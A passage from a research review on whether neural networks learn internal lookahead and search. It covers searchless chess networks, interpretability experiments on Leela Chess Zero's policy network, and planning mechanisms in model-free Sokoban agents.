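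The network's errors also suggest that it uses a heuristic. Du found that it was much worse at judging ladders that started out unusually short or long, and therefore left those out of the experiment. A procedure that read the ladder one move at a time would work for any length up to the maximum number of steps it could take. Du attributes the weakness to the training data, where long ladders almost never appear because players rarely continue a ladder once they can see the outcome. Du did not work out how the network computes the channel, so the first few layers could still be doing some step-by-step calculation.

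### Searchless chess in 2026

Searchless chess networks have improved since ChessBench, largely through better architectures. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input and adjusts its attention to the geometry of the board. It learned from games Leela played against itself, searching 600 nodes per move. On a scale that again fixes the 270M ChessBench model at 2299, the new network reached 2374 in a single forward pass and 2466 with one ply of enumeration. The single pass used less than a fiftieth of the ChessBench model's computation per move.

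An older convolutional network from the Leela project, with about as many parameters as the newer one, was rated only 2096 in a single pass. A better network of the same size can therefore supply some of the strength that used to come from search. However, the new architecture also made Leela more than 100 points stronger with search, and versions of Leela with this architecture beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments.

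Other recent comparisons find a similar range of ratings without search, and higher ratings with it. In *CHSM8* (2026), the strongest searchless models are rated between 2230 and 2580 against Stockfish. A weaker model, ChessLFM, gained about 310 points from its own search, which took 30 times as long per move. A network in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) rose from 1658 with its policy alone to 3251 with 100,000 searches per move, although the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) notes that, with full search, Leela was rated 3444 and Stockfish 3652 on a widely used list of chess programs in April 2026. Those ratings come from a different pool of players, so subtracting 2374 from them would not measure the contribution of search.

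Miłosz and colleagues considered whether imitation holds the networks back. A move that is best for a program that will search again next turn may not be best for a network that cannot search. The network also reaches positions that a searching player would have avoided, and it has had little training on them. To correct both problems, they continued training Leela's network on games it played against itself without search. The best version in their rating table gained only 16.6 ± 8.3 points. These problems therefore do not seem to explain most of the gap, although the extra training lasted only about 2,000 steps.

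### Can training replace the search?

On one reading of these results, a network with enough training can learn whatever a search provides. Jones's exchange rate is the most direct evidence, and networks have caught up with some older programs that search. AlphaGo Zero's network came close to AlphaGo Fan. The Chessformer network with one ply of enumeration is rated 2466, level with the 2470 that AlphaZero scored with 400 simulations in the ChessBench tournament, if the two rating scales are as close as their shared reference point suggests.

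On the other reading, the gap persists because a search, unlike the network, works through the particular position and can refute a tempting move that resembles thousands of good ones. The ChessBench model's losses fit this reading, since it usually played well until one tactical error decided the game. Ruoss and colleagues found that their largest model was still much weaker than Stockfish, and were unsure whether more scale would close the gap.

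The two readings partly concern different gaps. One is between a network and a fixed search, and better networks can close it. The other is between a network and its own search. It may never close because, as the Chessformer results show, each improvement to the network also improves the search. Expert iteration depends on this second gap, since it can continue only as long as the search finds better moves than the network that guides it.

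Even a permanent gap would not show that the network has no internal search. A network that compared a few lines of play, each three plies deep, before choosing a move would still lose to an external search that examined thousands of positions. Nor would the absence of a gap show that the network searches internally. A network that used the XOR rule for Nim would already play perfectly, so an external search would not improve its moves, but the network would not be searching.

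Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers, which limits how many steps of internal search could fit into a forward pass. Small networks with 8, 16 and 32 layers but the same number of parameters solved 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5% of the puzzles. The results did not keep improving with more layers, although one might expect them to if networks used the layers to look further ahead. However, the deeper networks also had narrower layers, which may have cancelled any benefit.

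### Why playing strength does not measure lookahead

A player can be strong because it evaluates positions accurately or because it calculates far ahead. A network that evaluates positions very well without looking ahead could have the same rating as one that looks four plies ahead but evaluates the resulting positions crudely.

Monroe and Chalmers describe a position from a game between Leela and Stockfish that one of their networks judged better without search than Stockfish did with it. Leela had built a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break. The network gave 92.8% probability to the only move that held the draw, and rated a draw as by far the most likely result. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated the position as clearly winning for itself. It kept evaluating the game as winning for more than 100 moves, much further than the network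 could plausibly have looked ahead in one forward pass.

Puzzles seem to be a better test of lookahead because they have a definite solution several moves deep, but a network can improve at puzzles while becoming a weaker player. Miłosz and colleagues trained one copy of Leela's network directly on puzzle solutions. Its accuracy on new puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by 258 points, and it scored about 22% against the original network. This suggests that either puzzle accuracy doesn't measure lookahead or lookahead doesn't determine playing strength.

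Accuracy does fall as solutions get longer. Miłosz and colleagues tested Leela's network on positions with a forced checkmate in one to five moves, and required it to find a mating move at every turn. Some of the decline is due to this scoring rule, since longer puzzles offer more chances to make a mistake. If the position after the first move of a mate in five is about as hard as an ordinary mate in four, dividing the two success rates gives a rough estimate of how often the network found the first move:

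| Moves to checkmate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solution correct | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |
| First move correct (estimate) | 99.9% | 98.9% | 93.7% | 83.3% | 75.2% |

The estimated decline is less steep but still clear. A network with limited lookahead would produce this decline, but so would one that recognises mating patterns, if the signs of a longer mate are subtler and rarer in the training data.

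Ratings can even put players in the wrong order. One model in *CHSM8* was rated 1890 against Stockfish, and ChessLFM with its search was rated 2001. Those ratings predict that the model would score about 35% against ChessLFM, but it scored 57.5%.

The evidence that Leela's policy network represents future moves comes from inside the network, because ratings and puzzle scores could not have shown this. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (2025) found information there about positions up to seven moves ahead.

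## Leela Chess Zero: future moves inside a policy network

Leela Chess Zero's policy network learns from visit counts, which do not record the lines of play that the search examined. But three research projects have found representations of later moves inside one version of the network, and have tested whether these representations affect the move it chooses. The papers use "move" to mean one turn by either player (a ply), so their "third move" is the player's second turn and their "seventh move" is the player's fourth.

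### One token per square

The version they studied, T82, is a transformer with 15 layers. Jenner and colleagues report 109 million parameters, while Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek report about 95 million in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. Ruoss and colleagues describe the T82 network in their ChessBench tournament as convolutional, but the interpretability papers describe a transformer. Leela's developers trained T82 on searches guided by an earlier Leela network.

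The network keeps a separate vector of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. In every layer, 24 attention heads pass information between squares. For every pair of squares, each head computes a weight that sets how much one square receives from the other. A feed-forward step then updates each square's vector separately. Finally, the network scores a move using only the vectors for the squares the piece leaves and lands on. This led Jenner and colleagues to guess that the network might also store future moves on the squares involved, which gave them specific squares to examine.

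The network normally receives the seven previous positions and the current one. Jenner and colleagues trained it a little further so that its output no longer depended on the previous positions. They could then add or remove a piece without inventing a game history to match. The adjusted network played as well as the original.

### Patching the square of a later move

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that are hard to solve with simple rules. They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning move and a solution at least three plies long. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave at least 50% probability to each of the player's moves in the solution, and a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters gave each of them at most 10%. The weaker network also had to give at least 50% to the opponent's reply, so the reply was usually obvious. About 22,500 puzzles, or one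 in 40, passed.

In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6 and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network chooses the knight move by looking ahead, the activations on h4 should affect that choice, even though the rook does not get there until the third ply.

The researchers tested this with activation patching. They replaced Leela's activations on one square, in one layer, with those from a slightly altered board on which it no longer favoured the winning move. In the early layers, the altered square mattered most, since it was the only difference between the two inputs. In the middle layers, the third ply's target square (h4 in the example) became important. In the last layers, the important square was the first ply's target (g6), where the network computes the move's score.

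In layer 10, patching the third ply's target square lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the target squares of the first and third plies. These largest effects averaged only 0.55.

Patching the target square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect when that square differed from the first move's target square. Jenner and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that removing the opponent's best reply does not make the first move any worse. If so, the experiment could miss a representation of the reply even if the network uses one, because it only measures how far the right move's probability falls.

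### From the third ply back to the first

Information on h4 can affect the knight move only if some part of the network carries it to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one at a time and found that L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had a much larger average effect than any other. This head has 4,096 weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest was the one that carries information from the third ply's target square to the first's.

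They then set that single weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by over 1.5, which would take a move from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The whole network has about 1.5 million attention weights, so this is a very precise intervention. But in most puzzles the drop was smaller, so L12H12 cannot be the only route.

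A second group of heads seems to work out the consequences of a future move. Each of these heads attends along the moves of one type of piece. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads among the network's 360. In the example, a rook head could carry information from h4 to the squares a rook there would attack along the h-file. The researchers blocked the information leaving the third ply's target square, but only in the heads for the piece that would move there. They left the link to the piece's starting square intact, so the network could still represent the move. In 60% of the puzzles with solutions longer than three plies, this lowered the log odds of the right move by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

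The activations also encode the third ply's target square. Jenner and colleagues trained a probe that takes the first ply's target square and scores every other square as a possible target for the third. The probe uses the same kind of calculation as an attention head. On puzzles outside its training set, it found the right square 92% of the time after layer 12. The same probe reached 15% on the control network with random weights, while random guessing among the 64 squares would reach 1.6%. Most of the probe's accuracy therefore depends on what Leela has learned.

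### What the choice of puzzles leaves out

These results do not measure how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games, because the researchers chose puzzles where lookahead seemed most likely and Leela already found the right move. They required the right move because nobody knows which future moves to look for when the network may be following a wrong line. Requiring an obvious reply also made the probe's predictions easier, because each puzzle had essentially one continuation.

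The filter also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures the piece that just moved. The effects were generally weaker in the remaining 17% of selected puzzles, where removing L12H12's single weight even had less effect than removing the other 4,095.

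A network could learn a detector for positions in which a rook will be able to give mate on h4 once a pawn has left the h-file. The detector would use only the present board, but it would store important information on h4. Under the definition used here, this would still count as lookahead if the information represented the rook move and affected the choice of the knight move. But it would be much less general than a procedure that can follow unfamiliar lines. One way to tell the two apart is to check whether the same parts of the network handle different kinds of lines and more distant plies.

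### Five and seven plies

Diogo Cruz made this check on the same network in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, using longer solutions from the original puzzle set and 2,200 further puzzles with solutions of exactly seven plies. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which plies land on the same square, numbering the squares in the order they first appear. In a line labelled 112, like the knight sacrifice on g6, the first two plies land on one square and the third lands on another. In a line labelled 123, all three plies land on different squares.

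The effects of individual attention heads depended heavily on the type of line. L12H12 had its largest effect on 112 lines, while no single head had a strong effect on 122 or 123 lines. L12H12 also had a larger effect when the line ended in checkmate, whereas another head, L12H17, had a larger effect when it did not.

The size of the effect at the fifth ply again depended on the type of line. It was strong in 11223 lines, where the opponent captures the piece that made the third ply and the player then moves elsewhere. It was almost absent in 11233 lines, where the player's fifth ply lands on the square the opponent has just moved to. The third ply showed the same pattern, with the effect strongest in 112 lines and weakest in 122 lines. Cruz therefore suggests that the network applies similar mechanisms at different distances. L12H12 fits this suggestion because it also carries information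 from the fifth ply's target square to the first ply's.

The signal is weak by the seventh ply. Patching the target square of the seventh-ply move has a small effect in most types of line, and a probe for that square does only slightly better than one on a random network. The order of effects seen at the third and fifth plies only partly holds. Cruz concludes that seven plies is close to the network's limit. The puzzles may overstate even this range, since their solutions are mostly forced. To find enough puzzles, Cruz also had to accept some where the weaker network gave the first move a probability of up to 20%.

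In lines where all five plies land on different squares, probes also located the opponent's moves (the second and fourth plies) with high accuracy, although the fourth ply was harder to locate than the player's own fifth. Again, patching those squares had no significant direct effect, so it is unclear whether the network uses this information.

The repeated pattern suggests that one mechanism serves several plies and different pieces, which makes a separate detector for every tactic less likely. But Cruz says the experiments cannot definitively separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A set of fairly general patterns, such as "my piece gets captured and then I move elsewhere", could produce much of the same evidence.

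### Two candidate lines

Internal search requires more than following one line, so Cruz also looked for positions where the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. After either move, the network had to give at least 70% to a particular reply and then to a particular third ply. The first and third plies of the two lines had to land on four different squares, and neither line could end in mate. Only 609 of about four million Lichess puzzles met these and a few further conditions.

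For the patching experiment, Cruz altered the board in ways that damaged both lines. Replacing the activations on the target square of B's first ply consistently raised the probability of A, and vice versa. Replacing the activations on the target square of B's third ply also often raised the probability of A's first move. A later move in the line the network did not choose therefore affected its choice between the two. The effects were small, and the detailed results came from small groups of 36 to 111 puzzles each.

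This is the best evidence so far that the network represents more than one line, but the network could produce this result without comparing them internally. The moves' probabilities add up to 1, so if patching lowers B's score, A's probability has to rise, even if nothing earlier in the network has compared the two. In most of these puzzles, L12H12 seemed to handle the lines separately, carrying information from A's third ply to A's first and from B's third ply to B's first. The exceptions were two positions Cruz composed by hand, each with two ways to force mate. In those, the head also linked squares from different lines.

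A newer Leela network, BT4, also seems to process candidate moves mostly in parallel. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* replaced BT4's attention and feed-forward steps with approximations made of many simpler features, most of them inactive at any one time. It removed features one by one to find which ones affected each candidate move. The features formed largely parallel pathways for different moves, and the important information gradually gathered on each move's starting and target squares.

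One position in that work shows how these pathways can produce a mistake. White could checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture on g7 35.8%. The pathway for the queen move carried information about the bishop on d3, which supports the mate, and about a black rook on f7. The analysis traced the mistake to features that gave too much weight to a defensive role for White's pawn on g2.

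### Solutions that disappear before the output

Sandmann and colleagues found that this also happens often in T82. They used a technique called the logit lens to read a complete set of move probabilities from every layer. For example, to see what the network would play after layer 10, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the result through the usual output step.

The policies obtained from successive layers became stronger with depth, but not steadily. In a tournament between them, the Elo rating rose only from 993 at layer 5 to 1082 at layer 10, then climbed to 1356 at layer 12, 1670 at layer 13 and 2268 for the full network. Their move rankings also had little in common with the final ranking until about layer 12, so the middle layers do not simply hold a rougher version of the final answer. The late jump in strength comes at roughly the depth where L12H12 passes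 information about the third ply to the first.

Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which a middle layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. They used nearly the same filter as Jenner and colleagues. The network had to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played, so it could handle the rest of the solution. Four other Leela networks showed the same kind of forgetting.

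A middle layer might have favoured the right move by luck, or because it favours captures in general. The researchers therefore repeated the lookahead experiments on these puzzles. Patching the third ply's target square produced the same pattern of effects, though they were somewhat smaller. A probe predicted the third ply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

The researchers also tested whether lookahead produced the correct answer in the second-to-last layer. They examined 2,068 forgotten puzzles where patching had detected lookahead and this layer ranked the correct move first. Removing the single weight in L12H12 displaced that move in 29.9% of cases, while removing the head's other 4,095 weights displaced it in 9.8%. Removing the single weight together with the corresponding weight in a second head, L13H3, displaced the move in 44.4%. Lookahead thus produced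 the correct answer in a substantial share of these puzzles. In the others, the information may have travelled by another route, or the middle layers may have reached the answer without looking ahead.

### A lost checkmate

In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen, giving check. Every other move loses: Stockfish rates the best of them as more than four pawns worse for Black than an even position. These are the probabilities that Sandmann and colleagues read from several layers:

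| Black's move | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1, check (wins) | 45.7% | 47.9% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen takes h2, check | 23.8% | 31.0% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Queen to c8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Queen to d7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

The winning move already ranks first after layer 0, the first of the 15 layers, but this is probably not due to lookahead. The other moves with high probabilities there are also queen captures, which suggests a general preference for taking pieces. The change at layer 12 is more informative, because from there on the network distinguishes sharply between two captures that both give check. The probability of the winning capture rises to 88.3%, while that of the capture on h2, which loses the game, falls from 23.3% to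 3.3%.

The last two layers then reverse the decision, and the network retreats its queen to c8. The winning move's remaining 5.8% probability still depends on lookahead. Removing the single weight in L12H12 lowers it to 1.0%.

The value output also misses the win, giving Black a 1.4% chance of winning and a 96.0% chance of losing in the puzzle position. Once the capture on f1 is played, the estimated chance of a Black win rises to 99.8%. A program that tried each legal move and used the network to evaluate the resulting positions would find the mate at once.

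### A preference for safe moves

In the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% of the solutions involve a sacrifice and about three quarters begin with a check. The network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3% of these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safety, which is usually good chess but fails in these positions.

Sandmann and colleagues measured how much properties such as king safety and threats would change, on average, if one played the moves a given layer favours. They scored these properties using the hand-written evaluation terms of an older version of Stockfish. McGrath and colleagues had used the same terms in 2022 to train probes that read chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations. Such probes show which properties of a position a network represents, but they do not test for lookahead. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's early and middle layers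 favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

They then altered the activations in layer 13 to make the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Changes in random directions had much less effect.

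The experiment supports the idea that a preference for safety suppresses the right moves, but some of the improvement may have a simpler cause. Puzzle solutions are unusually aggressive, so making the network more aggressive should help even where it has not found the solution. With the same change, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. The change was also large, since the vector added to every square was half as long as an average activation vector. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether their safety measures just picked out captures, checks and sacrifices. This explained part of the effect, but three of the four measures worked better than it would predict.

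### The search finds what the network loses

The network may have made these errors because it copied a flawed target. Miłosz and colleagues doubt that visit counts are a suitable training target for a player that cannot search, and they cite the suppressed solutions as an example. The newer Leela network they studied ranked the winning move second in 71% of the puzzles it failed. Their additional training moved some of these moves back to first place, but it recovered no solution with an initial probability below about 5%.

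Sandmann and colleagues tested this explanation by running the search that produces Leela's training targets on all 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the right move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had been in the training data, the target would have favored the right move, so the training target doesn't explain these failures, even if visit counts are a poor guide elsewhere.

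More likely, the last layer applies a preference that usually helps. The policy in the second-to-last layer was closer to the search target than the final output on 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles, but on only 7.3% of the puzzles the network solved. Some of this difference is a selection effect, since the forgotten puzzles are by definition ones where the final output was wrong. But the difference also fits a network that reduces its average error across ordinary positions and makes mistakes in rare ones.

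A little explicit search corrects most of these mistakes. Leela found the right first move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles when it could search up to eight positions, and in 97.8% when it could search up to 800. The search evaluates the position after the winning move directly, so it can choose that move even though the policy network gave it a low probability.

### Which parts of a search have evidence

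The experiments provide good evidence that Leela's network looks ahead along a few lines in tactical positions. They do not show that it reproduces the Monte Carlo tree search whose results it learned to imitate. The evidence differs for the four things a search has to do:

| Part of a search | Evidence inside the network | What nobody has found |
|---|---|---|
| Branching | Later moves in two candidate lines affect the choice between them | A tree with several replies to the same move |
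| Evaluation | Heads for each type of piece carry information about where a future move would lead | A value attached to a future position |
| Backup | L12H12 carries information from the third and fifth plies to the first | A step that takes the opponent's best reply or averages over many |
| Choice | The output turns the scores of all moves into probabilities | A comparison of whole lines before the output |

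The last row is weak evidence for search, because every policy network chooses among moves this way, even one that uses only heuristics. The rows for branching and backup matter more.

The value output is another reason to doubt that the network backs up values as a minimax search does. On the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value output put the player's average winning chance at 21.6% before the first move and 75.6% after the right move. Sandmann and colleagues also averaged the winning chances after every legal move, weighted by each move's policy probability, and got 23.0%, close to the 21.6%. The network therefore evaluates these positions roughly as if it were going to play its own move, which is often wrong. An evaluation based on the best line would have been much higher.

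A full copy of the search would not fit into the network's 15 layers. When Sandmann and colleagues generated the training targets for the forgotten puzzles, a typical search made 861 visits, and each visit to a new position required another run of the network. Such a search uses as many as 13,000 layers of computation, and each visit depends on the results of earlier ones. The network can process several lines in parallel, but it has far too few layers to revise its choice of lines hundreds of times. At most, it could have learned a much shallower search or a shortcut to the result.

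The network may still perform a shallow search, which the existing experiments were not well suited to detect. The clearest sign would be that its choice of move depends on the opponent's options. Suppose a sacrifice works against one reply but fails against another. If the network performs something like minimax, weakening its representation of the reply that refutes the sacrifice should make it more likely to play the sacrifice. Jenner and colleagues mostly excluded such positions by choosing puzzles with an obvious reply, and Cruz required the network to assign at least 70% probability to the reply in each line. Both restrictions made a future move easier to identify but left few positions in which the network would have had to compare replies.

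## Sokoban: planning learned without a search to imitate

Leela's policy network may look ahead because it learned to imitate a search, or because it learned chess, where a player who ignores future moves tends to lose. Networks that learn from reward alone help separate these explanations, because if they also plan, a network can learn to plan internally without imitating a search. The best-studied networks of this kind play Sokoban.

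### The puzzle and the reward

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and the level becomes unsolvable if that corner has no target. Pushing one box onto the nearest target can also block another box's path. Levels in the standard research collection have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of eight by eight squares.

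*Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argued that human players must plan ahead to avoid such mistakes, and that artificial agents should also benefit from simulating moves. Its "model-free" baselines, which had no model of the game's rules, solved less than 60% of levels after a billion training steps.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model-free network could do much better. Their agent received 10 points for completing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. Training made actions more likely if they led to more reward than the network had predicted. The network never saw a correct move to copy, but it could still learn from rewards many steps away. Each step of delay reduced a reward's weight by 3%, so completing a level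 50 steps later still added about 2.2 points to the value of a move.

### The DRC network

Guez and colleagues called their network the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Each of its layers has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square. These numbers form 32 grids, called channels. At each update, a layer combines the information on each square with that on the neighbouring squares, using the same weights everywhere on the board.

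The version that most researchers study, DRC(3,3), has three such layers and runs through them three times before every move. Each run is called a tick. The network therefore applies nine layers in sequence per move and keeps its memory for the next one. Nothing in the design requires it to generate or compare routes.

After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels. A large network without memory (a ResNet) solved 96%, and a network designed around a planning method called value iteration solved 56%. DRC(3,3) had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by just 3.5% on levels with seven. It also solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels when Guez and colleagues made it wait for up to ten steps before its first move. They judged planning by behaviour and did not look for plans inside the network.

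### A map of future moves

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined the activations of a DRC(3,3) agent that solved 97.3% of new levels. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction, if any, from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction, if any, in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes used only the 32 numbers that a layer stored for that square, yet they far outperformed probes given the puzzle itself.

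The plan appears to encode routes more than the timing of moves. Probes that predicted the agent's action one to ten steps ahead did only slightly better than the baseline, even though their input was a layer's activations for the whole board.

To test whether the agent used this map, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They altered its activations to mark the squares on the short route as "never" and to point the agent or the box towards the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. These are the success rates on 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals:

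| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random change, layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plan also improved while the agent waited. Bush and colleagues kept the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the map increasingly matched the agent's later actions. During training, the agent began to benefit from waiting at about the time the map became readable.

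These levels were simple and hand-made. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on hard levels from the standard collection. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. When they changed the planned direction of a box, the agent's action changed accordingly in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. The difference is partly because the agent often did not follow changes that would have left a box stuck. If they forced a poor route and then stopped intervening, the agent usually found a better one.

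### Walking in circles

The same researchers found that the agent sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, although every step costs reward. Most loops begin within the first five steps of a level. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops, which suggests the agent was looping to gain computing time. Its planned routes also grew by 2.03 squares per step during loops, compared with 1.37 at similar moments in other levels.

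The extra time prevents hasty moves. In the levels that the agent solved only after waiting, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait. Reward training had therefore taught the agent both to plan and to delay irreversible moves until the plan was complete.

### How the plan grows

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues traced the mechanism to individual weights. They found that 59 of the network's 96 channels, the path channels, store routes. For example, a high value on a square in a "right" channel means a box on that square will move right. Erasing the values the path channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully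 explain the difference.

Suppose a box stands on the first square of a corridor and its target is on the fifth, so the box has to move right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. In a simplified version of the mechanism, the network first activates the "right" channel at square 1, because of the box, and at square 4, because of the target. One set of weights then extends the route forwards from square 1 to square 2, and another extends it backwards from square 4 to square 3, so the two halves meet. Other weights stop the route from continuing past the target.

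If a wall blocks the route, the network puts a negative value there. The weights that extend routes backwards then carry the negative value back towards the box and erase the last part of the route. Another route can take its place, so the weights that build a plan also let the network backtrack.

When a box has two possible routes, the channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level where a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were active at first, but within two steps the slightly stronger one had shut off the other. When the researchers removed the weights between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

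They analysed one network in detail and found the same main components in four others trained separately. The mechanism also works beyond the training levels. After they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, the agent solved a level on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards (including the outer walls).

### Whether this is internal search

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They looked for a value attached to each complete plan and found none. The number of waiting steps the network needed on a level also had little relation to the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm.

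The later work found a different form of comparison, in which the network represents alternative routes and weakens those that hit obstacles, and the strongest route suppresses the rest. This meets this report's definition of internal search, at least for a single box's route, and is more direct evidence than anyone has found in Leela. Internal search is easier to find in Sokoban because there is no opponent and a plan needs only one sequence of moves.

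However, the network evaluates routes crudely. Routes grow by only a few squares per tick, so a short one usually connects the box to the target first and is chosen. The researchers exploited this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. It is also unclear whether the network compares complete solutions for all four boxes. In one level, the agent kept trying to put two boxes on the same target.

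Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer. They argue that the strength of a route acts as a learned value, which differs from the training reward because it leaves out the penalty for each step. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer requires an explicitly represented objective, and it is debatable whether activations that spread from the targets meet that requirement, but the evidence for a planning process does not depend on whether they do.

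### MCTSnet: a search built into the network

A year before the DRC paper, Guez, Weber and colleagues at DeepMind took nearly the opposite approach by building the stages of Monte Carlo tree search into a network (*Learning to Search with MCTSnets*, 2018). MCTSnet uses a perfect simulator of the game to grow a tree of future positions, and learned components handle selection, evaluation and backup. Each position has a vector instead of visit counts and average values, and the network learns how to use the vector's contents.

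MCTSnet was trained to predict the moves of an ordinary MCTS program that ran about 2,000 simulations per move. With 25 simulations, MCTSnet solved 84% of levels. Ordinary MCTS solved about 30% with the same number, and needed about 20 times as many to match MCTSnet.

This does not show that imitation leads a network to search internally, since the designers supplied both the tree and the simulator. In a more relevant control experiment, they replaced the simulator with a sham that returned the same position whatever the move, so the network could repeat its computation but never saw a future position. This network learned from the same search and solved fewer levels than MCTSnet. Guez and colleagues measured only its success rate, which does not show whether it learned to plan internally.

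### Separating recurrence, task and training target

The DRC results show that a network can learn to plan without a search to imitate. But the DRC differs from Leela in task and architecture as well as training target, so the results don't rule out an effect of imitation.

In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of the effect of recurrence, meaning memory carried from one move to the next. They trained similar Sokoban networks with and without it, using about the same amount of computation per move. The recurrent networks earned more reward and gained nothing from layers beyond the first two to four. With the largest computing budget, the non-recurrent networks were still improving at 16 layers. The team also applied Bush and colleagues' probes to two recurrent networks. The two-layer network started with a less complete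 plan than the four-layer one but caught up over the next few moves. Recurrence therefore lets a network spread its planning over several moves.

But a network can plan without recurrence. Bush and colleagues found preliminary evidence of a plan in a 24-block ResNet trained on reward, where the planned box routes became more accurate up to about the tenth block. A smaller ResNet in the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues also represented its future moves, but had to compute them afresh each time. It solved 59.4% of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 76.6% for DRC(3,3). Recurrence alone is also not enough for strong play. Guez and colleagues tested a recurrent network whose memory was not laid out like the board. It solved only 74% of ordinary levels, and a smaller version did not benefit from waiting.

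There is less evidence about how the task affects planning. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on Mini PacMan, a maze game with moving ghosts, and saw little sign of the map of agent moves they had found in Sokoban, though probes could read a modified version of it. Moving ghosts may make long plans less useful, but the two games differ in many other ways. A version of Sokoban that allowed pulling would be a cleaner test of whether irreversible mistakes encourage planning.

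The effect of the training target is the least clear. Guez and colleagues did train DRC networks to imitate an expert's moves as well as with reward. In both cases the larger network generalised better than the smaller one, but they compared only performance. The evidence so far leaves a gap where the comparison matters most:

| Network | Trained on | Memory between moves | Evidence of planning inside |
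|---|---|---|---|
| DRC | Reward | Yes | Probes, interventions and analysis of weights |
| Sokoban ResNets | Reward | No | Probes and some interventions |
| DRC | An expert's moves | Yes | Not examined |
| Leela's policy network | Visit counts | No | Lookahead along a few lines, in a different game |

The missing experiment is to train identical DRC networks on the same levels, some with reward and some to predict the visit counts of a search. Researchers would then use the same probes and interventions to compare networks that solve equally many levels. Including versions without recurrence would show whether the effect of the training target depends on memory.

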